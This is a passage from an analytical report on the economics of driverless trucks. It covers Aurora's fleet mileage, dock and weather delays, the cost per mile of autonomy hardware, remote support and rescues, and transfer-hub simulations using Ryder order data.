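Aurora's total driverless mileage passed 370,000 in April and stood at nearly 440,000 at the end of June, so the whole fleet added about 70,000 miles in nine to 13 weeks. Fewer than two trucks running 4,000 miles a week could have covered that. If five trucks shared the distance, each averaged between 1,100 and 1,600 miles a week, no more than an ordinary truck with a driver. Some of them were probably busy with tests, so this average is not a fair measure of what the technology can do. But the Werner figure describes the busiest part of a tiny fleet over a short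 period, so multiplying it by 52 doesn't show how far a truck would run in a year.

Aurora's *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) mentions an earlier record of nearly 18,000 miles in one month, a rate of nearly 216,000 a year, but it has the same weakness, because the truck that set it had the highest mileage in the fleet.

Aurora's plans depend on keeping up that rate across many more trucks. It expects 200 driverless trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. In the same May call, its chief financial officer, David Maday, put the price of Transportation as a Service, in which Aurora runs the truck itself, at $1.50 to $2.00 a mile plus a fuel surcharge. At $2.00 a mile, each truck needs 200,000 paid miles a year. An analyst asked Maday whether 4,000 miles a week was the right assumption, and he said mileage would depend on the customer's routes and how often loads were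 available. MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) quotes his target as 200,000 to 250,000 miles a year.

Forecasts that Aurora paid for are slightly more cautious. In a study reported by FreightWaves, the consultancy Steer Group projects that if deployment goes quickly, 170,000 driverless trucks will cover 33 billion miles a year by 2035, or about 194,000 miles per truck.

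Aurora's growing fleet will provide a better test of annual mileage. More than 20 of its new trucks had been built and were joining the fleet by the autumn, and the company expects to have 200 by the end of February 2027, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Until those trucks have run through a winter and a slack season for freight, 150,000 miles a year looks like a safer planning figure for a carrier than 225,000. The lower figure is close to what today's average truck would cover if it worked the same days but didn't stop at night.

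### What keeps a sleepless truck waiting

In some weeks of 2025, bad weather stopped driverless trucks more than sleep stops human drivers. Aurora said that weather such as rain, fog and wind constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time that year. Its newer software can drive in all three conditions, though the company was still preparing it for heavier rain in the spring. Refuelling is a smaller problem. A driverless truck needs someone to fill its tank, and Aurora has begun trials in which truck-stop staff do this.

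Docks are harder to deal with because they belong to the customers. Trucks on shorter trips spend a larger share of the day at docks. The table shows the most miles a driverless truck could cover in 24 hours at 60 miles an hour if it spent 1 hour and 49 minutes at each end of every trip and always had another load waiting.

| Length of trip | Miles per day | Share of the day in motion |
|---|---|---|
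| 1,000 miles | 1,180 | 82% |
| 500 miles | 1,000 | 70% |
| 230 miles (Houston to Dallas) | 740 | 51% |
| 60 miles | 310 | 22% |

Long hauls therefore benefit most, and a 60-mile route like Detmar's only works well because sand loads quickly. Carriers can shorten the wait by leaving the trailer behind and picking up one that is already loaded (drop-and-hook), but they then have to buy more trailers, and the customer needs room to park them. Transfer hubs, where local drivers take over the trailers, also use drop-and-hook.

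Many warehouses also close at night. Suppose a driverless truck leaves Fort Worth at noon and reaches Phoenix at 3 a.m. Fort Worth time. If the warehouse opens at 7 a.m. Fort Worth time, the truck waits four hours. A single driver leaving at the same time would arrive at 1:30 that afternoon, so the driverless truck makes the trip 10.5 hours faster but delivers the goods only 6.5 hours sooner. It could have left at 4 p.m. and delivered them just as early, so a carrier with driverless trucks will want to rearrange its customers' schedules too.

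Trucks also drive some of their miles empty. More goods go into Florida than come out, for example, so trucks that deliver there often have to drive a long way for their next load. ATRI found that trucks ran empty for 16.7% of their miles in 2024. At that share, a truck covering 225,000 miles a year would carry freight for about 187,000 of them. Automation saves the driver's pay on empty miles as well as loaded ones, as long as the truck would have had to drive those empty miles anyway. But if a carrier sends a truck out at 2 a.m. only because automation allows it, and finds no load for the way back, it pays for fuel and tires on a return trip that earns nothing.

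The amount of freight also limits utilisation. Carriers already had trucks parked in 2025 for lack of loads, and driverless trucks do not create more freight. Aurora expects the routes it could serve by 2028 to carry 60 billion truck miles a year. That would take about 700,000 trucks at ATRI's average mileage, but only about 267,000 at the rate Aurora reports for Werner. Higher utilisation across the industry would therefore mostly reduce the number of trucks needed. The first carriers to automate can pick the busiest routes and fill their trucks day and night, but later ones will find this harder.

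### What on-board computers did for utilisation

On-board computers, which carriers began fitting in the late 1980s, were an earlier technology that promised to keep trucks busier. The more advanced ones let a dispatcher see where each truck was and send its driver a new assignment. In *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003), the economist Thomas Hubbard used federal surveys of truck owners from 1992 and 1997 to estimate their effect. He found that by 1997 the advanced computers had raised utilisation by an estimated 13% on the trucks that had them, and by 3% across the industry. The gain was larger than in 1992, which suggests that carriers needed years to learn how to use the new information. Some kinds of haul gained a great deal and others almost nothing.

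Thirteen percent is much less than the doubling that Aurora promises, but the two technologies work differently. On-board computers helped dispatchers find loads for trucks whose drivers still had to sleep. Automation removes the need for sleep, but dispatchers must still find loads. Hubbard's result is therefore a poor guide to how far the mileage of driverless trucks can rise, but a better one to how quickly carriers will achieve the increase and how much it will depend on the route.

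### When waiting costs less

Removing the driver also lowers the cost of an idle hour. Wiskich (2025), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, modeled trucks running 800 kilometers between Melbourne and Sydney, Australia's busiest long-haul route. With a driver, each hour of the trip costs AU$70, of which AU$50 is for the driver and AU$20 is for other costs of time, such as later delivery. Without a driver, each hour costs AU$30, which is the same AU$20 plus AU$10 for remote support and similar costs. Neither figure includes the cost of the truck.

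Not having to pay a driver matters most for battery-electric trucks, which have to stop and charge. An hour at the charger costs less than half as much without one. The saving is reduced because drivers on this route have to rest for about half an hour anyway and can charge the truck meanwhile. Automation has a larger effect on speed in the model, because without a driver's wages it pays to drive slowly and use less energy. The cheapest speed for a diesel truck falls from the legal limit of 100 kilometers an hour to 87, which stretches the trip from eight hours to just over nine. Battery trucks slow to less than 86, so they can carry smaller batteries or stop to charge less often. Wiskich finds that automation helps battery trucks compete with diesel about as much as a fall of AU$50 per kilowatt-hour in battery prices would. Nearly all of that help disappears if driverless trucks have to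 keep to the speeds that are cheapest with a driver.

Wiskich does not count any gain from longer working hours. The model assumes that every truck is on the road for 60% of the year, with or without a driver. At that rate a truck with drivers would cover about 300,000 miles a year, which only relays of drivers could achieve. The result therefore separates the value of cheaper time from the value of more miles, which can favour different speeds. Driving faster makes sense when another load is waiting, because each hour saved brings the next payment closer, but not when the truck would arrive before the warehouse opens. The truck that left Fort Worth at noon could have driven to Phoenix at 53 miles an hour, burned less fuel and still arrived as the warehouse opened.

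## Hardware cost per mile and the price each vehicle can bear

At today's prices, the equipment that replaces a truck's driver adds 60% to 75% to the cost of a new tractor, and the truck has to earn that back.

### What a truck's kit contains

Aurora's kit consists of two computers, high-resolution cameras, imaging radar, a lidar that the company designed and other sensors, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The truck also has to change. Volvo Group's *The Volvo VNL Autonomous* lists duplicate systems for steering, braking, communication, computation, power management, energy storage and motion control on Volvo's driverless model. The driving computer also has to read the truck's wheel speeds and work its turn signals and hazard lights, according to Aurora's *Volvo’s first commercial autonomous truck*.

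A loaded truck needs a long distance to stop, so it has to see far ahead. Aurora says the lidar in its second kit reaches one kilometer, which leaves more than 34 seconds to react at highway speed. Waymo (2024) puts the range of a robotaxi's sensors at up to 500 meters. A car going 30 miles an hour takes 37 seconds to cover that distance, so in town it gets about as much warning from a shorter-range sensor.

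These differences explain only part of the price gap. A Waymo car carries 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and a driverless car needs backup brakes and steering too. The Chinese developer Pony.ai takes most of the parts in its truck kit from its robotaxi kit and duplicates six systems, according to *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup* (2025). But Pony.ai intends its trucks for "1+4" convoys, in which a person drives the first truck and four driverless trucks follow, which is easier than driving alone from Dallas to Houston.

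Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from small production runs. Aurora had 25 trucks operating in late July, and only a handful were the new model, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The engineering firm Roush fits the kits to finished tractors and will start with capacity for 1,000 a year. If a backup brake system costs $20 million to design and test (a made-up figure), that adds $20,000 to the cost of each truck when spread over 1,000 trucks, but only $500 when spread over 40,000.

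Pony.ai's robotaxis show how larger production runs can lower hardware costs. The company cut the cost of its robotaxi kit's parts by 70% in one generation, with cuts of 80% for the computer and 68% for solid-state lidar, according to The Robot Report. He Xing, who runs its truck business, said in KrASIA's *Pony.ai outlines deployment plans for heavy and light duty robotrucks* that building cars in batches of about 1,000 had allowed the company to move to factory installation and sensors made to carmakers' standards. He expects to deploy only 500 to 1,000 heavy trucks over the next two to three years, while the robotaxi fleet should pass 3,000 by the end of 2026. Trucks can use the robotaxi's cheaper parts, but truck-only parts will stay expensive for longer.

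### What the kits cost

Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) puts the extra upfront cost of equipping a truck at $125,000 to $150,000, the range Axios reported. The bank forecasts a cost of $35,000 to $40,000 in 2035. If the cost fell by the same percentage each year, it would be about $77,000 in 2030. A year earlier, Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* had forecast $50,000 for 2030. The two forecasts may be consistent if the newer one assumes a steeper fall at first, but neither is precise enough for a carrier to plan to the nearest $10,000.

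*Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora's second kit should last a million miles and cost at least 50% less than the first. Aurora hasn't published either price, but if the first kit cost what Goldman estimates, the second costs $75,000 or less. Aurora expects a third kit to be cheaper still, with production due to start in the second half of 2027.

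Quoted prices for car kits are much lower, but they don't cover the same things as Goldman's truck figure. Waymo puts its sixth-generation hardware, which has 13 cameras instead of 29, at under $20,000 per vehicle, less than half the cost of the previous set, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $125,000 for the whole car and says the bare vehicle costs around $38,000, which leaves about $87,000 for turning it into a robotaxi. Fitting the kit, backup systems and import duty on a car made in China could account for some of the roughly $67,000 beyond the hardware, but the report gives no breakdown. Goldman's truck figure is more comparable to the $87,000 than to the $20,000, because it covers the whole extra cost of the vehicle.

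China has the cheapest robotaxis. Pony.ai expects its 2027 robotaxi to cost less than RMB 230,000 (about $34,000), including the base car and the self-driving kit, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026). If the base car costs RMB 150,000, the kit costs under $12,000.

All these car figures are costs to the company that runs the cars. A household would pay a retail price, which also covers the carmaker's overheads, the dealer and a profit. The Argonne National Laboratory report *Total cost of ownership quantification* assumes a car sells for 1.5 times what it costs to make. At that markup, a $20,000 kit would add $30,000 to the retail price.

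### Turning a price into a cost per mile

To set a kit against a driver's wage, a carrier has to spread the purchase price over the kit's life and add interest. The capital recovery formula does both. It gives the equal yearly payment that repays a loan in full:

yearly cost = K × i(1 + i)ⁿ / ((1 + i)ⁿ − 1)

K is the price of the kit, i the interest rate and n the number of years. At 8% over five years, the fraction is 0.2505, so a $150,000 kit costs $37,600 a year. In the first year, $12,000 of that is interest and $25,600 repays the loan. By the fifth year, the interest is about $2,800. The five payments total $187,800, so interest adds a quarter to the price. A carrier that pays cash bears the same cost, because it gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere.

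With its yearly cost spread over ATRI's average of 85,991 miles a year, a $150,000 kit costs 44 cents a mile and a $125,000 kit costs 36 cents. A $75,000 kit would cost 22 cents a mile, and a kit at Goldman's 2035 price would cost 10 to 12 cents. By comparison, the driver costs $1.03 a mile.

Ten years is a more reasonable service life for a kit on a private car, because households keep cars longer and wear them out more slowly. The fraction of the purchase price charged each year is then 0.149, so a $20,000 kit costs $2,980 a year, or 25 cents a mile at 12,000 miles a year. At a retail price of $30,000, the same kit costs 37 cents a mile. Relief from driving is worth about 17 cents a mile to the typical owner in the earlier example. The car kit costs much less to buy than the truck kit, but it costs more than half as much per mile and provides only a sixth as much value per mile.

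Aurora has arranged to avoid the upfront price of the hardware. Axios' *Aurora picks Continental to help scale self-driving trucks* (2023) describes a deal in which the parts maker Continental, whose automotive business is now a separate company called AUMOVIO, pays to produce the kits and maintains them, and Aurora pays it by the mile. The supplier's price per mile has to cover the capital cost and the risk it takes that a truck stands idle while its kit gets older.

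### Wear and ageing

Driving wears out a kit through vibration, heat and road grit. A kit also becomes outdated with time, as better ones come out or the maker stops supporting the old computer. Interest and annual licences add up with time too. A truck that runs more miles a year spreads these time-based costs over more miles, but it wears out the kit sooner.

Pony.ai designed its heavy-truck kit for 20,000 hours or one million kilometers, and its kit for small city trucks for the same hours but only 600,000 kilometers. The heavy truck covers more distance in those hours because it drives faster. The robotaxi kit has a design life of 10 years or 600,000 kilometers, about 373,000 miles, according to China Daily's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025). A household that drives 12,000 miles a year would use less than a third of those miles in ten years. A maker that sells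 to households could therefore make a less durable kit and charge less.

The table shows the cost per mile of a $150,000 truck kit at 8% interest, assuming it becomes obsolete after five years unless it wears out first. The third column assumes the kit wears out after Aurora's million miles, and the fourth assumes half that.

| Miles per year | Compared with today's average | Kit lasts 1,000,000 miles | Kit lasts 500,000 miles |
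|---|---|---|---|
| 85,991 | 1.0 times | $0.44 | $0.44 |
| 150,000 | 1.7 times | $0.25 | $0.35 |
| 225,000 | 2.6 times | $0.18 | $0.34 |
| 258,000 | 3.0 times | $0.18 | $0.34 |

If the kit lasts a million miles, tripling annual mileage cuts its cost per mile to 41% of what it was. The cost would fall to a third only if the kit never wore out. Above 200,000 miles a year, the kit wears out before it becomes obsolete, so extra miles save only a little interest. The cost per mile cannot fall below 15 cents, which is $150,000 divided by a million miles.

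Hardware durability doesn't affect the cost per mile of a truck with average mileage, which covers only 430,000 miles in five years. For a truck that runs day and night, halving the hardware's life nearly doubles its cost per mile. Carriers that plan to run trucks around the clock therefore depend most on Aurora's hardware lasting a million miles, which is still a design target. By June, Aurora's entire driverless fleet had driven less than half that distance.

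The tractor wears and ages too. Sun, Sujan and Jatana (2024), in *Systemic Decarbonization of Road Freight Transport*, separate the two effects when they estimate what a used truck will sell for:

resale value = new price × exp(A × years + M × thousands of miles)

A and M are negative numbers estimated from used-truck prices. A measures how much value the truck loses each year, and M measures how much it loses with every thousand miles. Suppose a $200,000 tractor loses 10% of its value each year and another 0.1% with every thousand miles. After five years at the average mileage, it has covered 430,000 miles and is worth about $77,000. It has lost $123,000, or 29 cents a mile, close to the 28.3 cents that ATRI found carriers spending on tractors in 2025.

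If the truck runs three times as far each year, the formula gives a loss of $167,000 over 1.29 million miles, or 13 cents a mile, which is 45% of the original cost per mile. This estimate is probably too low, because few trucks reach that mileage without a major engine repair. Tripling the annual miles lowers ATRI's 28.3 cents a mile to 19 cents if half of it is wear, or to 24 cents if three-quarters is.

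ATRI's figures suggest that wear has a large effect on how quickly trucks lose value. Less-than-truckload carriers, which combine several customers' goods in one trailer, run each truck fewer miles a year than long-haul carriers do. If trucks lost value only with age, these carriers would pay far more per mile. They pay 29.3 cents, partly because they buy cheaper tractors without bunks and partly because they keep their trucks longer.

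The 28.3 cents also understates the cost of a new tractor, because carriers put off replacing trucks in 2025 and small fleets often buy used ones. A new $200,000 tractor, financed at 8% and sold for $77,000 after five years, costs 43 cents a mile at average mileage. ATRI cites an estimate that tariffs have added up to $35,000 to the price of a new truck. Higher tractor prices strengthen the case for automation if each driverless truck runs more miles, because the carrier then needs fewer tractors.

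### The highest price each vehicle can bear

The capital recovery formula also works backwards. Instead of turning a price into a yearly cost, it can turn a yearly saving into the highest price at which the kit breaks even:

highest price = v × m × ((1 + i)ⁿ − 1) / (i(1 + i)ⁿ)

As before, v is the per-mile value of autonomy and m is the number of miles driven per year. At an 8% discount rate, a saving of $1 a year is worth $3.99 today if it lasts five years and $6.71 if it lasts ten.

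Automating the average truck saves $88,400 a year in driver pay and benefits, which over five years justifies a kit price of about $353,000. The typical car owner gains $2,000 a year, which over ten years justifies about $13,400. Neither figure includes running costs such as remote support. The table shows results for different truck mileages and values of the owner's time, with the car held at 12,000 miles and 400 hours a year.

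| Vehicle | Value per year | Years | Highest kit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, 85,991 miles a year | $88,400 | 5 | $353,000 |
| Truck, 150,000 miles | $154,200 | 5 | $616,000 |
| Truck, 225,000 miles | $231,300 | 4.4 | $838,000 |
| Car, time worth $10 an hour, a quarter of the burden relieved | $1,000 | 10 | $6,700 |
| Car, $20 an hour, a quarter relieved | $2,000 | 10 | $13,400 |
| Car, $40 an hour, a quarter relieved | $4,000 | 10 | $26,800 |
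| Car, $20 an hour, the whole burden relieved | $8,000 | 10 | $53,700 |
| Car, $80 an hour, half relieved | $16,000 | 10 | $107,400 |

At 225,000 miles a year the truck's kit wears out after 4.4 years, so the price the truck can bear rises by a factor of 2.4, less than the 2.6-fold rise in mileage. That row also assumes the carrier has enough freight to fill the truck and would otherwise have paid drivers to haul it.

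Goldman's figure of $125,000 to $150,000 is well under half of what even the average truck can bear. After paying for a $150,000 kit, the carrier has about $50,800 a year, or 59 cents a mile, left to cover remote support and any other new costs. Waymo's figure of $20,000 is 1.5 times what the typical car can bear, and the gap is wider at a retail price of $30,000. If the car's true extra cost is nearer $87,000, only the richest owner in the table would break even.

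The ten-year life favors the car, because an owner who expected the kit to pay for itself within five years, as the carrier does, would pay no more than $8,000. In the survey by Daziano and colleagues, the average household offered even less, only $4,900 for full automation. But people drive new cars more than old ones, about 16,000 miles in the first year and about 10,000 in the fifteenth, according to the Argonne report. The report also shows that a correct cost per mile has to discount the miles as well as the dollars, because the benefit of a mile driven in year nine comes nine years after the purchase. If mileage falls steadily between those two figures, the owner who gains 17 cents a mile could pay about $16,000 instead of $13,400.

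Households with above-average incomes would buy first. A $20,000 kit breaks even for an owner whose travel time is worth about $30 an hour, which under the federal rule means a household income of about $124,000 a year. For a $30,000 kit, the income is about $186,000. Millions of American households earn that much, so a carmaker could find buyers long before the kit made sense for the typical family.

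### How cheap a car kit would have to be

The claim that automation doesn't pay in a private car depends on kits staying expensive. A $5,000 kit would cost the typical owner $745 a year and provide relief from driving worth $2,000. At a markup of 1.5, a carmaker would have to build the kit for about $9,000 to sell it at the $13,400 limit. Pony.ai's robotaxi suggests that Chinese makers may be close to that cost. Goldman argues that if hardware becomes cheap enough to bring robotaxi rides down to $1 a mile or less, consumers will be able to afford it in their own cars.

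The claim that trucks pay back sooner is much harder to overturn. Ignoring interest, a $150,000 truck kit that saves $88,400 a year pays for itself in 1.7 years. A car kit worth $2,000 a year must cost less than $3,400 to pay for itself faster than that. Between $3,400 and $13,400, the car kit is still worth buying but takes longer to pay back than the truck kit. An $8,000 car kit, for example, takes four years.

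The $3,400 threshold falls as truck kits get cheaper. If the truck kit costs $75,000, the car kit has to cost less than $1,700 to pay back first, and at Goldman's 2035 truck kit price, less than about $850. If the truck runs 225,000 miles a year, the threshold is $1,300 even at today's truck kit price of $150,000. For the typical owner, the car kit pays back first only if the truck kit costs more than 44 times as much. That large a gap looks unlikely because the two kits can share most of their parts.

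An owner whose time is worth $80 an hour gains $16,000 a year, so a car kit that costs less than about $27,000 would pay back before a $150,000 truck kit. Waymo's hardware would fall below that threshold if sold at cost, but not at a $30,000 retail price. If the truck kit costs $75,000, the threshold drops to about $13,600.

Cheap hardware also doesn't guarantee a low price for the owner. The Cybercab's $29,990 price leaves little room for an expensive kit unless Tesla is selling at a loss. But the $299 monthly subscription costs about $24,000 in present value over ten years, discounted at 8%. That is well above the $13,400 that relief from driving is worth to the typical owner.

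## Costs that stay, appear or shrink when the driver leaves

After paying for a $150,000 kit, the average carrier keeps about 59 cents of the $1.03 a mile it used to spend on the driver, and any new expenses have to come out of that 59 cents. The carrier still has to pay for fuel, the tractor and trailer, repairs, tires, tolls, insurance and permits, which cost ATRI's average carrier $1.31 a mile in 2025.

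*Measuring What Matters*, a white paper from Boston Consulting Group (Xue, Bert and colleagues, 2025), says a carrier has to start paying staff to monitor the trucks remotely, inspect and repair the sensors, rescue trucks that stop on the road, and handle the data. If the truck drives itself only on the highway, a local driver also has to haul the trailer at each end. Developers publish almost none of these costs, so the amounts have to be estimated from wages and a few disclosures.

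### Remote support

The cost of remote support depends mainly on how many moving trucks one person can look after. If w is that person's hourly cost, N the number of trucks and s their speed, then

remote support per mile = w / (N × s)

At $40 an hour and 60 miles an hour, one person per truck costs 67 cents a mile, which would use up the whole saving. One person for five trucks costs 13 cents a mile, for ten trucks 7 cents and for thirty trucks 2 cents. Most of the reduction therefore comes from going from one truck to ten, and going to thirty adds little. Wiskich's Australian model sets remote support and similar costs at a fifth of a driver's hourly cost, which is equivalent to five trucks per person if the two jobs pay the same.

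A small fleet can't reach these ratios. Staffing one desk day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about $350,000 at the same wage. For a fleet of five trucks that each run 150,000 miles a year, the desk would cost 47 cents a mile. For thirty such trucks, with about nine moving at any moment, it would cost 8 cents a mile.

### People who meet the truck

A driver walks around the truck before setting off and notices most of what is wrong with it. On a driverless truck, a technician has to do this inspection and also check and calibrate the sensors. If this work takes an hour and costs $60, it adds 6 cents a mile to a 1,000-mile trip and 26 cents a mile to a 230-mile trip. The truck also has to clean its own cameras, which a driver could wipe by hand, and Aurora built better sensor cleaning into its second kit.

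Having truck-stop staff refuel the trucks, which Aurora is trying out, is cheap by comparison. If refuelling takes a $30-an-hour employee 20 minutes every 1,000 miles, the labour costs 1 cent a mile.

Rescues could cost much more. When a truck stops and can't continue, the carrier may have to send a driver, a tow truck or a guard, and may owe the customer a penalty. According to MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, 88% of Aurora's loads in that quarter needed no on-site support, just short of the 90% the company wanted before launch. About one load in eight therefore needed a visit. If each visit cost $500, the average would be $60 a load, or 26 cents a mile over 230 miles. Over 1,000 miles it would be 6 cents, or more if longer trips run into trouble more often.

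The 88% is the company's own count from before it took anyone out of the cab, and the software has improved since. Aurora reported that every driverless load through June 2026 arrived on time, which means long breakdowns must have been rare. But a truck can get roadside help and still arrive on time.

### Software, maps and data

Copying software to another truck costs almost nothing, so the software's cost per mile falls as more trucks use it. The cost per mile of opening a route falls in the same way. Aurora approved its Dallas to Laredo route for driverless trucks six weeks after its first supervised runs there. If opening a route cost a hypothetical $1 million, the first-year cost would be $1.33 a mile with five trucks each running 150,000 miles a year, and 7 cents a mile with a hundred. Data costs rise more directly with mileage, because someone has to transmit and store part of what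 each truck's sensors record.

### Fuel and insurance

Xue and colleagues estimate that automated driving would cut fuel use by 10% to 15%, through smoother steering and braking and more time at 55 to 65 miles an hour. That would save 5 to 7 cents a mile. Their evidence comes from Aurora and a press release by TuSimple, a developer that has since closed its American business. No independent party has confirmed the saving across a working fleet. Carriers could also get part of this saving by limiting the speed of trucks with drivers.

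Eliminating overnight idling is a more certain saving. A driver asleep in the bunk often runs the engine for heat or cooling, which burns a little under a gallon of fuel an hour. At eight hours a night for 200 nights, that costs roughly $4,500 a year, or 5 cents a mile. Many tractors have a small auxiliary engine that uses far less fuel, so few carriers would save that much.

Insurance costs 10.6 cents a mile, and premiums have risen by an average of 4% a year, according to Ezzy's slides. If driverless trucks crash less, insurers should eventually charge less for them, and halving the premium would save about 5 cents a mile. Premiums may be higher at first, though. McKinsey's *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?* predicts that the cost of insuring driverless trucks will decline as the software matures, which implies that it starts high. Aurora has logged 440,000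 driverless miles without a collision that it attributes to its own system, but that is too few for an insurer to learn much about rare fatal crashes.

The table adds up the larger items for a long trip and a short one, in dollars per mile.

| Item | 1,000-mile trip | 230-mile trip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver pay and benefits | saves 1.03 | saves 1.03 | ATRI's survey of carriers |
| Steadier driving | saves 0.06 | saves 0.06 | Studies linked to developers |
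| Kit at $150,000 | costs 0.44 | costs 0.44 | Goldman's price, assumed five-year life |
| Remote support, ten trucks per person | costs 0.07 | costs 0.07 | Assumed |
| Fuelling by staff | costs 0.01 | costs 0.01 | Assumed |
| Inspection | costs 0.06 | costs 0.26 | Assumed |
| Rescue | costs 0.06 | costs 0.26 | Aurora's 2024 rate, assumed price |
| **Left over** | **0.45** | **0.05** | |

Only the driver's cost comes from a survey of many carriers. The other costs could be far off, but the difference between the two trips should remain, because inspections and rescues cost about as much on a short trip as on a long one. A truck that ran 150,000 miles a year instead of the average 85,991 would save another 19 cents a mile on its automation kit.

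### Transfer hubs and the shortest haul worth automating

Highways are easier for software than city streets and loading docks, so several developers planned to automate only the highway part of the trip. In McKinsey's description of the transfer-hub model, a local driver takes the trailer from the customer's warehouse to a yard near the highway. Staff there couple it to a driverless truck and inspect the truck, which then drives to another yard near the destination. A second local driver delivers the trailer.

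Each trip then has a fixed cost that doesn't depend on its length. It includes the detour to the hub, the two trailer swaps, the inspection and the less efficient local driving. If F is that cost and s is what the carrier saves on each highway mile, the shortest haul worth automating is

minimum haul = F / s

In the example above, s is 57 cents a mile, which is $1.09 in savings less 52 cents for the kit, remote support and fuelling. Inspection and rescue make up $120 of F. If the local truck and driver lose an hour at each end to swapping, waiting and driving back empty, the hubs add another $182, based on ATRI's average truck cost of about $91 an hour. That brings F to about $300 and the minimum haul to about 530 miles.

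| | Saving per highway mile | Fixed cost per trip | Minimum haul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's kit, through hubs | $0.57 | $302 | 530 miles |
| Today's kit, direct to customers | $0.57 | $120 | 210 miles |
| 2035 kit and rare rescues, through hubs | $0.90 | $247 | 270 miles |
| 2035 kit and rare rescues, direct to customers | $0.90 | $65 | 70 miles |

The 2035 rows use Goldman's forecast price for the kit and assume that one load in a hundred needs rescuing.

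McKinsey also expects automation to save more on longer routes. It thinks carriers are unlikely to profit from autonomous hub-to-hub trucks on routes under 100 miles, and that routes of 200 to 400 miles will become profitable only as the hardware gets cheaper and the software needs less remote help. It estimates that automation could cut the cost per mile by 42% on routes above 1,500 miles. Europe has the largest potential savings per truck in McKinsey's analysis but the slowest adoption, partly because much of its freight travels short distances.

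The 42% saving is optimistic. On ATRI's average cost, it would save 98 cents a mile, almost the whole cost of the driver, even after paying for the kit, the hubs and the control center. The 2035 figures in the table give a saving of about 74 cents on a 1,500-mile route, or 31%. McKinsey's estimate is higher partly because drivers who spend nights away from home cost more than average, and partly because it assumes fewer accidents and lower repair bills. McKinsey also says favorable costs depend on hardware, remote operations and maintenance becoming substantially cheaper, so the 42% is a forecast for the 2030s.

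### The Georgia Tech simulations

McKinsey's estimate is for a route, but a truck also has to travel from where one load ends to where the next begins. Georgia Tech researchers used order records from Ryder, a large American logistics company that helped pay for the work, to test how much this travel matters.

Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Optimizing Freight Operations for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks*, started with a week of orders from October 2019 that stayed within seven south-eastern states. They used the 494 of these 2,090 orders in which a truck made a single delivery and drove home empty. They placed 17 hubs near where Ryder's trucks most often joined the highway and assumed that a driverless mile costs 25% less than one with a driver. Loading and unloading each took half an hour, and a pickup could move by up to an hour either way. A scheduling program then assigned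 the highway trips to 50 driverless trucks.

Shipping through the hubs was potentially cheaper for 437 of the orders. Their weekly cost fell 27%, from about $387,000 to $282,000. With 30 hubs and driverless miles that cost 40% less, the saving reached 40%.

Some of the saving came from driving fewer miles rather than from wages. A driver has to go home, so Ryder's trucks ran empty for half their miles on these orders. A driverless truck can go straight to the nearest waiting load at any hour and stay away from its base for weeks, and in the simulation those trucks ran empty for 33% of their miles. The whole system drove 10% fewer miles, which would have cut costs by 10% even if driverless miles had cost the same as other miles.

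Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks*, extended the exercise to the whole country, with 6,842 loads over four weeks, 100 hubs and 100 driverless trucks. They again used loads with an empty return, which averaged 242 miles. Costs fell by 25.2%, of which 13.0 points came from driving fewer miles and 12.2 from a lower cost per mile. About 4,800 of the loads went through the hubs, and the others were still cheaper to send directly with a driver.

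These savings were fairly robust. With half as many hubs, costs still fell by at least 19.7%. When loading took two hours instead of 30 minutes, the program sent fewer loads through the hubs, but total costs rose only a little. Planning one week at a time worked almost as well as planning the whole month, but planning one day at a time sharply reduced the number of loads that driverless trucks carried. This was because the trucks were often in the wrong place in the morning.

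Ryder's loads were unusually good candidates for these gains, though. The average truck in ATRI's data runs empty for 16.7% of its miles, while the simulated driverless trucks in the national study still ran empty for 29%. A carrier that already finds return loads can't expect to gain another 13% from flexible schedules.

Empty returns also explain how hubs could pay off on loads of 242 miles, which McKinsey considers too short for now. A human-driven truck that returns empty drives two miles for each mile of freight, while a driverless truck that runs empty for 29% of its miles drives 1.4. At the simulations' $2 a mile and 25% discount, automation saves about $1.90 per mile of freight, compared with 50 cents if both trucks run equally full. The savings then cover a fixed cost of $300 per trip after 160 miles instead of 600.

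The simulations also omit the cost of building and staffing the hubs. The national study's saving is about $345 for each load that went through the hubs. At the prices assumed above, inspections and rescues would take $120 of that, unless the 25% discount already covers them. The hubs' rent and wages would come out of the rest. Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck also found that local drivers at some hubs would not have enough work to fill a week, and suggested outsourcing those trips or combining them with other local deliveries.

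### Driving to the customer's yard

Aurora is trying to do without the hubs. In May, it expected most of its 2026 revenue to come from trips between customers' own facilities, and it was preparing to drive inside the yards of Hirschbach, Detmar and Werner. Its trucks already drove seven miles of ordinary streets to and from the highway in Houston. The sand trucks it runs for Detmar go directly from Detmar's base in Midland to a mine in Monahans.

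By the calculation above, skipping the hub cuts the minimum haul with today's hardware from 530 miles to 210, so many more American routes are long enough. But the truck then has to cope with gates, forklifts and pedestrians, and the developer has to prepare each site, which replaces the hub's cost per trip with a cost per yard.

Whether it is worth preparing a customer's yard to avoid using a hub depends on how much the customer ships. Suppose preparing a yard costs $50,000. At ten loads per working day, that is $20 a load in the first year, but at one load a week it is almost $1,000. In the example, a hub costs $91 per load at each end, so preparing the yard pays for itself within a year at about 550 loads, or a little over two per working day. Large warehouses and factories easily ship that much, but many smaller customers don't. McKinsey expects hubs to give way slowly to direct driving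 between 2027 and 2040, beginning with warehouses right next to a highway.

### Why published costs per mile differ so much

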